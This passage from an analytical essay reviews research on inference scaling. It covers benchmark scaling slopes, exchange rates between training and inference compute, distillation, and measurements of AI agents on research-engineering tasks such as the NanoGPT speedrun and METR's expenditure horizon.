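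The benchmark results are more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues measured each model's gain per tenfold increase in tokens, from the point where it began to solve tasks to the point where its curve flattened. They then correlated these slopes with release dates, using a measure that is 1 if every newer model has a steeper slope than every older one and 0 if there is no relation. The correlation was 0.94 on the main set of cybersecurity tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Each non-cyber benchmark had six models, so 0.60 means that the newer model had the steeper slope in 12 of the 15 pairs.

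Most of the progress between model generations came from solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. Newer models solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, were more reliable on five, and used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on four. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

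Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, reaches a less favourable conclusion from published benchmark results. He took the ten best models at each token budget and grouped the results by half-year of release. Scores at a given budget rose over time, and on most benchmarks models could use more tokens before their scores peaked. But the gain per additional token showed no consistent trend, and on AIME it declined.

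Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of units. A ten-point gain between 1 million and 10 million tokens is 1.1 points per million tokens, while the same gain between 10 million and 100 million is only 0.11, though both are ten points per tenfold increase. If newer models keep improving over a longer range, their gain per token can fall while their gain per tenfold increase holds steady. The decline on AIME may also reflect how close to full marks the best models already were. The upward shift of the curves matters more for costs, because it lets a company match earlier best results with fewer tokens.

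Larger models may not use tokens more efficiently because of their size alone. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) studied a family of models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of adjustable size. A model's chance of success fell roughly exponentially as problems grew. For instance, a model that solves 37% of problems of size 10 would solve about 14% at size 20 and 5% at size 30. Success fell more slowly in larger models, with diminishing returns to model size, but output length grew with problem size in much the same way across all the models. These models are small by current standards, and the result doesn't cover improvements in training methods, which may account for most of the gains that AISI observed.

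### Gains beyond the compute used in training

Some newer curves may keep rising because of what Tillman calls compute extrapolation, in which performance continues to improve as a model uses more compute per task than it did in training. This can happen with any learned way of using more compute, such as a longer chain of thought, more passes through a looped network, or a larger team of agents.

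Tillman sets the reference point, N, so that tasks using at most N operations account for 99% of the total training compute. N is not simply the largest amount that any training task used, because a single outlier could distort that figure. If every task used 10^17 operations except one that used 10^21, the model would have learned almost nothing from that one task. A model displays compute extrapolation if the same method keeps yielding gains above N.

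He describes the result with two numbers, which differ from the slope and ceiling of an ordinary inference scaling curve. His ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. A model that improves until it uses 20 times N has a ceiling of 20. His slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with what the earlier trend would have predicted. If f is a curve fitted to performance below N, and x is some larger amount of compute, then

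performance at x = f(N) + p[f(x) − f(N)]

Suppose a model scores 60% at N and had been gaining ten points with each tenfold increase in compute. On that trend, it would score 70% at 10N. If it actually scores 65%, p is 0.5. p would be 1 if the trend had continued unchanged and 0 if the extra compute had not improved the score.

McFadyen and colleagues' FrontierMath results fit Tillman's contrast between early and recent reasoning models. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off early, while later models generally kept improving up to larger inference budgets.

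The same pattern would appear without any extrapolation if developers had trained the newer models with more compute per task, because N would be larger and the curve would flatten later. Outsiders don't know N, so they can't rule this out. In the FrontierMath runs, McFadyen and colleagues limited each model call to 16,000 reasoning tokens and reached millions of tokens through repeated calls, tool use and compaction, rather than through a single long chain of thought. It is hard to say how that compares with the methods the developers used in training.

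The slope p is hard to measure because it depends on projecting f beyond the range where it was fitted. If f is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and performance is a percentage, f will eventually exceed 100%. The measured p must then fall, however well the model extrapolates. A fair test would need tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement, and a developer would have to publish its distribution of training compute.

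The distinction matters for automated research because training on long projects is expensive. If gains stop at N, a company that wants an agent to work productively for a month must first train it on very long tasks. If gains continue past N, the company can train on shorter tasks, and the agent's work can improve as soon as inference gets cheaper. Tillman expects ceilings to be higher in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognize small steps of progress, and to rise in other fields as models learn to recognize such steps there. AI research includes both kinds of work.

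### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning worsens results on some tasks. Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on problems that require tracking a state as it changes by fixed rules, such as the order of a row of cards after a series of swaps. A small early error corrupts everything after it, and the risk of error grew faster than the number of steps. Unaided accuracy fell below 50% after 19 to 31 steps.

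Tools recovered most of the lost accuracy. On one test, models that reasoned only in words scored between 17% and 42%, and models with tools scored between 76% and 94%. Training on examples of the best length improved accuracy by less than three points, which suggests that the errors did not come merely from writing too much. Yiu attributes the limit to attention, the mechanism through which the network uses earlier tokens to produce each new one. This need not seriously limit a research agent, which can usually write a short program to do the tracking.

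Errors of judgement are harder to check with a program. In the HealthBench runs, McFadyen and colleagues found that models sometimes reached a good answer and then moved to a worse one. A small pilot suggested that having a model choose among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues limited reasoning to about 16,000 tokens per call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there.

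Ruiloba Portilla found that in most half-year periods the models that used the most tokens did not score highest. This is weaker evidence that extra tokens lower performance, because it compares different models. A poor model may use more tokens because it has trouble solving the problems, and limiting its tokens wouldn't necessarily raise its score.

The problem had not disappeared by 2026. The HealthBench runs included Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released in February and March of that year, but the team reported the backsliding for all six models together, so newer ones may backslide less. On FrontierMath, where the models could run code, the same two models got more from one long attempt than from ten short ones. Long attempts seem safest where something outside the chain of thought can correct them, and an agent without such a check may do better to stop early or start again.

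## Exchanging training compute for inference compute

A developer can often reach the same score either by training a model with a lot of compute and letting it answer briefly, or by training it with less and letting it work for longer. For example, Snell and colleagues' small model could beat a much larger one on some problems. The exchange rate between the two kinds of compute determines how much training efficiency would have to improve to match a given gain in runtime efficiency. This matters because takeoff models usually treat training efficiency as the source of quality.

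### Curves of equal performance

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both logarithmic, a curve of equal performance joins all the combinations that give the same score. The curve slopes downwards because a model with more training needs less inference to reach that score.

The exchange rate, c, is the steepness of this curve. It is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by which inference compute must rise to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations reaches a certain score using 10^15 operations per task. To match it, a model trained with 10^25 operations needs 10^16 operations per task if c = 1, and 10^17 if c = 2. A higher c means that inference compute is a worse substitute for training compute.

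Andy Jones made an early measurement of this tradeoff in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained about 200 versions of the game-playing program AlphaZero on Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest moves and a tree search to look ahead, and Jones varied the search from 1 position to 512. For each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Since 15 is about 10^1.18, c was about 1.2.

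Jones was surprised that training compute and inference compute could be exchanged so easily. Jones suggests this is because a search has to improve only one move, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI collected estimates for several techniques that trade training compute against inference compute. Their rule of thumb was that each technique could save about one order of magnitude of compute in training or inference in exchange for somewhat more than one in the other. The table gives the largest exchange for each technique, in orders of magnitude, from Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. The last column is the inference figure divided by the training figure.

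| Technique | Training | Inference | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining (a smaller network, trained on more data) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Pruning (removing parts of a network) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive verification | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Overtraining and repeated sampling move a developer in opposite directions along the curve, and both get a poor price. Overtraining uses 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute to save only 0.7 of inference. Repeated sampling with a cheap verifier uses a million times the inference to save a factor of a thousand in training. This suggests a curve shaped like a rounded L, steep where training compute is scarce and nearly flat where it is plentiful. (The rows come from different tasks, so they don't trace one actual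 curve.)

### What reasoning models changed

The 2023 estimates predate reasoning models. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla made a newer estimate by grouping models by training compute and finding how many tokens the best in each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. He gives the exchange rate as 1.4, which would require a factor of 25, but these token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

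Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute. If the larger training run produced a network three times the size, each of its tokens would use about three times as much compute. The smaller model would then need only about five times as much inference compute as the larger one, and c would be 0.7. Many of the training figures are outside estimates, so the data fit any rate from about 0.7 to 1.4. They don't show that reasoning models have changed the rate much since Jones's experiment.

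Reasoning models have greatly extended the range over which developers can exchange training compute for inference compute. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute on a task as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model at the time. Even so, Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget.

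The exchange rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. When better training makes each extra token more useful, as on SciCode, cutting training also reduces the benefit of inference, so a constant c understates the loss.

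Training compute also comes in different kinds. Reasoning models are first pretrained to predict text and then trained with reinforcement learning. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts for o1 that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning gave the same improvement as 100 times as much inference. This exchange rate of 0.5 is more favourable to inference than the rate of somewhat over 1 in Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb.

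Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) treats this estimate with caution because the estimate relies on a few points from charts whose compute axes have no numbers. In a smaller experiment that Epoch AI cites, a better algorithm more than doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Doubling the gain for o1 would bring c back to about 1.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, for a model of a given size, the best share of training compute for reinforcement learning rose as the total budget grew. On small budgets, it was best to use nearly all the compute for pretraining. The experiments covered models with 20 million to 680 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For the larger models, however, more reinforcement learning hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts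 would succeed, while more pretraining could raise it.

### How to divide a budget

Epoch AI has turned the exchange rate into a production function, f(T, I), which gives the amount of output from training compute T and total inference compute I. It makes two assumptions:

1. With the same model, doubling inference compute doubles output, because the company can run twice as many copies. So f(T, I) = g(T) · I for some function g.
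2. The exchange rate is constant. Dividing training compute by any factor x and multiplying inference compute by x^c leaves output unchanged, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·x^c).

Setting x equal to T in the second equation gives f(T, I) = f(1, I·T^c). By the first assumption, this equals g(1) · I · T^c. Since g(1) is a constant,

f(T, I) ∝ I · T^c

If c = 1, a company that doubles both its training and its inference compute gets four times the output, because it runs twice as many copies and each copy needs half as much compute per task.

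Output here means work of a fixed standard, such as lines of code of a certain quality. The function therefore treats every improvement in a model as an increase in the amount of this work. It cannot represent a harder result that no amount of easier work could replace.

The same formula shows how to divide a compute budget between training and inference. If training compute T rises by 1%, inference compute I can fall by c% with no loss of output. When total compute is minimized, a small increase in T equals the reduction in I that it allows, so T = cI. Training should receive c/(1+c) of the total and inference 1/(1+c). Training's share is half if c = 1 and two-thirds if c = 2.

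In one of Epoch AI's examples, a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. With c = 1, it could use 10 for each and get the same output with 20 units instead of 101. The optimal shares differ by a factor of ten only if c is below 0.1 or above 10. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI once split its compute almost equally between training and inference. It was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year when leading models were training on about 10 trillion, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one.

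The best amount of inference compute per task also depends on the number of tasks. If c = 1, the model with 10^26 operations of training and 10^15 per task uses the least total compute for a hundred billion tasks, because training and inference each use 10^26 operations. For ten million tasks of the same difficulty, the best combination is 10^24 operations of training and 10^17 per task. Research involves far fewer tasks than a public chatbot does, which favours longer thinking. In practice, a company may use the same model for research and for its chatbot, and once the model is trained, only the inference compute matters.

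*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) asks how developers should train a model if they know they will sample from it repeatedly. Chinchilla, a standard rule named after a DeepMind model, recommends about 20 tokens of training data per parameter but ignores the compute needed to run the model. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and making k attempts with it takes about 2Nk operations for each token of answer length. A smaller network can therefore be trained on more data and make more attempts with the same training and inference compute.

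On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, the best Chinchilla-style model had 455 million parameters. It trained on about 9 billion tokens, made two attempts per question, and had a 27.3% chance of getting at least one right answer. With the same training and inference budgets, a model with 37 million parameters could train on about 115 billion tokens and make 27 attempts, which raised the chance to 49.9%. Smaller models trained for longer also did better on the other seven tests. However, all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the scores assume that someone can recognize a right answer.

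Commercial developers have moved in the same direction. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models are shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size. Smaller models cost less to serve to customers, which is enough to explain this trend whether or not developers plan for repeated sampling.

### A tenfold runtime gain in training terms

Suppose researchers make inference ten times as efficient. A model that used 10^15 operations per task can now do thinking that used to take 10^16 operations, at the same cost. How much would training efficiency have had to improve to produce the same performance at the same running cost?

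With c = 1, one order of magnitude of inference is worth one of training. The answer is a tenfold gain in training efficiency, equivalent to training the old way with 10^27 operations instead of 10^26. With c = 2, an order of magnitude of inference is worth only half of one of training, so the answer is 10^0.5, or about 3.2-fold. In general, a runtime gain of G is worth a training gain of G^(1/c):

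| Runtime efficiency gain | Equivalent training gain, c = 1 | Equivalent training gain, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (one year at the rate Tadepalli uses) | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 100-fold | 10-fold |

Ord gives almost the same range in his governance report, where he says that using ten times the inference compute improves performance about as much as using three to ten times the pretraining compute.

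The two options are equivalent only if the better-trained model still finishes each task within 10^15 operations. More training often goes into a bigger network, which needs more compute per token, so the model may have to write fewer tokens. The company must also use the whole runtime gain for longer thinking. If it runs ten times as many copies instead, each copy is as good as before.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

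The formula G^(1/c) works only while extra inference still helps. Jones's agents stopped improving once their searches were large enough, and Ruiloba Portilla found a plateau in every period he studied. If a model stops improving after ten times more thinking, a hundredfold runtime gain raises its quality no more than a tenfold gain would. Developers can use the remaining factor of ten only to run more copies. Epoch AI expects the exchange to hold over a few orders of magnitude at most, even when developers combine several techniques.

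For some tasks, extra inference compute cannot make up for less training. Repeated sampling does not help if a model's chance of success is zero, as it apparently was for the Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested on competitive programming problems. Epoch AI likewise observes that reinforcement learning has made tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute.

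On hard tasks, inference compute can become a worse substitute for training compute well before this point. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a scoring model chooses among many candidate answers. Generating more candidates beats more training when the scoring model is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. Many AI research tasks are both hard to do and hard to score, so exchange rates measured on exam questions probably overstate how well inference can replace training in AI research.

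Generating more tokens also takes more time, unless the company can divide the work into parallel attempts. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A system that works 50 times as fast as a person but needs 100 times as many tokens to reach the required standard would take twice as long. A better-trained model would reach that standard without the delay.

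Inference compute can be concentrated on hard problems, an advantage that c does not capture. A company can spend a thousand times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a routine one, as Ord notes, while a larger model costs more to run on every problem. If only a few research decisions need deep thought, the average cost of providing it may be small.

### Turning inference into training

Extra thinking can improve a model's answers, but a company has to pay for it each time. It can avoid some of that cost by training a model on the results of long reasoning, so that the model gives similar answers with much less reasoning. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's output.

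The savings can be large. In the running example, ten million answers with a hundred times the usual thinking would take 10^24 operations, or 1% of the original training run. If a model trained on those answers could do equally well with the usual amount of thinking, every later answer would take 10^15 operations instead of 10^17. More efficient inference reduces the compute needed to make this training data and to do reinforcement learning, which needs many attempts at each question. It therefore improves training even for a company that never lets its finished models think for longer.

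Ord's governance report describes two versions of the idea. In the simpler one, a reasoning model writes many proofs or programs, an automatic checker tests them, and the developer adds the best to the pretraining data for the next model. This would help companies that are short of high-quality text. For essays and other work without an automatic checker, a model could use more inference to edit and assess its drafts, but a mistaken assessment would put bad examples into the training data.

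The more ambitious version repeats the process many times, using each improved model to produce the training data for its successor. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification, and his main example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It started with a random network and repeated the following steps:

1. Two copies of the network play 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a tree search consults the network thousands of times, which makes the play much stronger than the network's own first guesses.
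2. DeepMind trains the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner of each game.
3. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

After 40 days and an estimated 1,160 rounds, the program had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a strong professional. Distillation had therefore turned a great deal of inference into skill that took little compute to use. But search still added more than 2,000 points to the final network's rating, so the program's best play continued to depend on inference.

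Ord doubts the method will carry over easily to language models. Each round might take too long or need a larger network, or the gains might soon run out. It might also work only in fields such as mathematics and programming. Every game of Go supplied a reliable training signal because Go has exact rules and a definite winner, which many research tasks lack.

As of October 2025, Ord had not seen an AI company use the full loop successfully on language models, although OpenAI had reportedly used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of making such data was falling quickly. By his median estimate, the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given score fell 73-fold a year, or 27-fold when he weighted the estimates by their precision and left out one extreme case. Companies can therefore increasingly afford the loop, but public data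 cannot show whether they are running it.

### Are recent gains mostly inference?

If most progress since 2024 has come from longer thinking, the first AI systems to match human researchers may be few and expensive to run. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure how much of the progress came from longer thinking. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with an earlier version of Sonnet that he took to be its starting point.

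Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different token budgets and extended it back to the number of tokens that the earlier model used. The gap between the two models at that point was the gain from training at a fixed budget. He attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning:

| Benchmark | Gain at a fixed budget (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
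|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer reasoning took up to 30 times as many tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed the gains about equally to training and longer reasoning, by comparing the reasoning model with and without its thinking mode. Ord points out that even with thinking turned off, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so this comparison credited training with some of the benefit of extra length.

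The shares in the table depend on the order of the calculation. Ord adds the training first and the tokens second. If he had first given the old model 30 times as many tokens, it might have gained little, because nobody had trained it to use them, and he would then have attributed most of the improvement to training. Either way, a user who wanted the full improvement on MATH had to pay for the longer answer.

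Epoch AI accepts that longer reasoning brought much of the benefit but doubts that it will stay as expensive. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall roughly five- to tenfold a year and names distillation as one cause, along with shorter reasoning, faster software and better chips.

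This reply works better for an established ability than for a new one. If costs fall tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. A company in a rapid takeoff might not be able to wait two years, and its most valuable research would probably need its newest and most expensive models. Epoch AI also warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Networks below a certain size may be unable to act as good general agents, however much reasoning they learn to imitate.

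The timing of past progress does little to settle the dispute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on several measures at about the time reasoning models appeared, but reinforcement learning, reasoning length and inference spending all increased within a few months of one another.

A better test would compare successive models at the same inference budget. Ord wants to know how the whole inference curve changes when a developer uses ten times as much reinforcement learning. If the curve rises at every budget, the training has made the model better with the same inference compute. If the curve only extends to larger budgets, users must spend more on inference to benefit. Outsiders can't run this test with released models, because each new model also includes other improvements.

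Another test, from Redwood Research, compares a model's cost with the cost of a human doing the same task. If a new model completes longer tasks at the same low fraction of human cost, it does not rely on inference scaling in the sense that worries Ord. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but its graphs illustrate the idea with invented data.

The inference scaling curves of Ruiloba Portilla and of McFadyen and colleagues somewhat support Epoch AI's view, since newer models scored higher at fixed budgets and often needed fewer tokens. Neither result separates the effect of distillation from that of better data or more pretraining. To do that, a developer could train a model on the outputs of its own long reasoning, test it with a short budget on unfamiliar research tasks, and repeat this for several rounds. Continued improvement on those tasks would mean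 that the model had retained abilities that previously required long reasoning. If the gains faded after a round or two, or appeared only on problems like those in the training data, the model would still need to reason at length.

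## What AI agents achieve on AI research tasks as budgets grow

Most published inference scaling curves come from mathematics, exam questions and cybersecurity, where an agent needs little besides tokens. AI research also requires experiments, and an agent may wait an hour for a training run to learn whether an idea worked. A larger budget therefore means more time and hardware as well as more tokens. Several groups have measured how well agents perform on research tasks with a numerical score, such as the time taken to train a small model.

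### Early tests against human researchers

In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in AI research engineering. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours the humans narrowly outscored the agents, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar crossover in replication. An agent received a recent machine-learning paper and had to write code from scratch that reproduced its results. A model graded the work against a detailed checklist that the team wrote with one of the paper's authors. For comparison, eight people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning attempted four of the 20 papers.

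OpenAI's o1 scored higher than the people at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, their best attempts averaged 41.4%, while o1 reached 26.6%. The comparison somewhat favors the people, who had three attempts at each paper and could use AI assistants.

The plateau appeared even though o1 couldn't quit early. Most models tended to stop before their time ran out, so for this comparison the team used software that kept o1 working and prompted it to proceed in small steps. On all 20 papers, this raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4% within the usual 12 hours. Tripling the time to 36 hours then raised it only to 26.0%.

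Many later tests use the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Timing stops when the model predicts unseen text to a set standard. Contributors cut the time from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. One of their inventions, the Muon optimizer (a procedure for adjusting a network's numbers during training), has since helped train much larger models.

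Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned this history into 19 tasks. In each, an agent started with one record-holding program and tried to match the next record. The score was the share of the human speedup that it recovered:

(old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record)

If the old record was 10 minutes and the next one was 8, an agent that reached 9.5 minutes would score 25%. No agent averaged more than 20% without hints, but the best averaged 46% when given pseudocode and written descriptions of the human solution.

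All the agents had the same search budget of at most 20 hours, so the benchmark doesn't show what more compute would have added. But how an agent uses its budget can matter. With all the hints, o3-mini recovered 24% of the speedup through independent attempts and 46% when it debugged failures and branched out from its best programs. With only one kind of hint or none, independent attempts generally did about as well as the more elaborate searches.

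Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini build on its own programs instead of starting each step from the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. Automated researchers in a takeoff would have to build on their own work, though current models are far stronger than o3-mini.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR introduced a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers make equal progress on a problem. Above that budget, humans achieve more for the same money.

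Suppose an agent speeds up a program by 2% for $1,000 and then finds nothing more, while human labour costs $2,500 for each 1%. The humans catch up when each side has spent $5,000, so the horizon is $5,000. A company would do better to stop the agent at $1,000, which is $4,000 less than people would have cost for the same speedup, and pay people for any further progress. Unlike a time horizon, this measure counts partial progress and includes the cost of experiments as well as tokens.

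METR applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, first estimating the cost of human progress. Two prolific contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. A language model estimated the effort behind each record from its code, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. METR raised that figure because the model had underestimated the contributors' reported hours. It settled on 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

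The true cost could be much higher because the estimate leaves out the earlier research that inspired some records and the contributors' background thinking, which one of them put at about 500 hours over a year. It also leaves out the few thousand dollars each contributor spent on computing.

The cost of each 1% improvement in training time stayed about the same as the time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. If that held generally, β in the research equation, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, would be close to zero. METR doubts it would hold over a wider range.

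METR ran six models as agents, once each, starting from a March 2026 record training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had up to five days and $10,000, including the cost of experiments on 32 H100 chips. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest is partly selecting lucky runs. To account for this, METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

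GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 initially appeared to make progress, but the reruns did not reproduce it, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. These speedups are as large as those from one or two typical human contributions. At METR's price for human labour, Opus 4.8 reached its horizon at $3,300, when its speedup was about 1.3%, so the thousands of dollars spent afterwards added only about 0.2 percentage points.

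The horizons depend heavily on the price of human labour:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. At 80%, a $10,000 run would still cost $8,000 if tokens were free. METR thinks its setup encouraged waste, because the agents had constant access to the chips and ran many experiments of little value. But it doesn't expect a more economical setup to change the horizons or the final speedups much, because the agents' curves had largely flattened by the point where they met the human line.

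The speedrun's maintainer reviewed Opus 4.8's and GPT-5.5's changes. About 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept, and these accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One of the best was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying timings in its own logs. The maintainer described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs" and as less useful for training other models than what people usually contribute.

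These are single runs on one problem. The starting program already included some improvements that AI systems had found, so agents might have done better on a program that only people had worked on.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for why agents progress quickly at first and then stall early. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, given enough time. An agent picks more apples per dollar but can reach only those below a certain height.

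Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach. The amounts spent on humans and agents are x_H and x_A, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples that are still on the tree. The share of apples left is then

h·e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−h)·e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both humans and agents pick. The second covers the high ones, which only humans can pick. (Cunningham and Shetty write λ where this formula has h, but λ already has another meaning in the research equation.)

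Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples, and that its rate is 1 per $1,000 while the human rate is 0.1. If each works alone, they pick these shares of the tree:

| Spending | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The agent leads until spending reaches about $3,400, which is its expenditure horizon in this example. Its first $1,000 buys 19% of the apples and its second only 7%, because few low apples remain. The human's second $1,000 buys almost as much as the first. Two copies of the agent that spend $1,000 each without communicating also get 26% between them, since they pick many of the same apples.

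A company should spend money on the agent until another dollar spent on it would yield no more than a dollar spent on people. In the example, this happens at about $1,350, whatever the total budget, and any money beyond that should go to people.

Cheaper inference can help in two ways. If it makes the agent ten times as fast for the same money, the agent can pick nearly all the low apples for $500, but it still stops at 30%. If the company instead spends the savings on longer thinking, and this extends the agent's reach to 50%, the agent can eventually pick half the apples. Cunningham and Shetty treat the reach of a given model with given software as fixed. On their account, more spending on the same system won't help an agent that has stalled, because it needs a stronger model or better software around it.

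In most takeoff models, by contrast, agents can fully replace human researchers once automation is complete, so a company can always get more research effort by running more copies. These models represent progress as a single number. The apple-picking model tracks low and high apples separately, because an agent's prospects depend on how many of the remaining apples are low as well as on how many remain in total.

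The two approaches agree if agents can reach everything (h = 1). The second term then disappears and the formula becomes e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A), so a dollar spent on agents is worth r_A/r_H dollars spent on people at any budget.

If agents can find improvements only up to a certain difficulty, each new generation brings a one-time jump in progress, after which people take over the work again. The jumps could still become self-sustaining if the improvements each generation finds make the next one more capable. Suppose a new generation's limit is ten points higher than the last one's. If the improvements it finds raise the following generation's limit by 12 points, progress accelerates. If they raise it by only eight, each jump is smaller than the last. Which happens depends on how many improvements lie just above the agents' present limit. Cunningham and Shetty present this part of the model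 only as a proof of concept.

A flattening curve is weak evidence for the model, because human progress also slows when a problem runs out of improvements. A better test would start both a fresh agent and a group of people from the program where an earlier agent stalled. The model predicts that the agent will find little and that the people will make progress at their usual proportional rate. If the second agent gained as much as the first, or if the people were just as stuck, the model would be wrong for that problem. It would also be wrong if a larger budget alone let the same AI model find improvements it couldn't find before. METR's runs fit the early stall, but no people took over from the agents' programs, so the runs don't test the prediction about people.

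### Later models and longer runs

Some newer agents have kept improving their results for days. In August 2026, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, reported 153 runs by 18 models on another track of the NanoGPT speedrun, where the aim is to use fewer training steps. Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The table gives the share of this gap that several models closed, calculated from the step counts in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

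| Model | After 24 hours | At its best | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (with Prime Intellect's agent software) | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7% | 8% | 3.7 |

Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the next 7.7 days, so its progress slowed sharply but did not stop. Muse Spark 1.1 removed only eight more steps after its first day.

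These curves probably show better results than a typical run would. Prime Intellect started at least three runs of most models and continued only the most promising one after about 24 hours. Two runs of the same model could differ by about 54 steps at that point, more than the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5.

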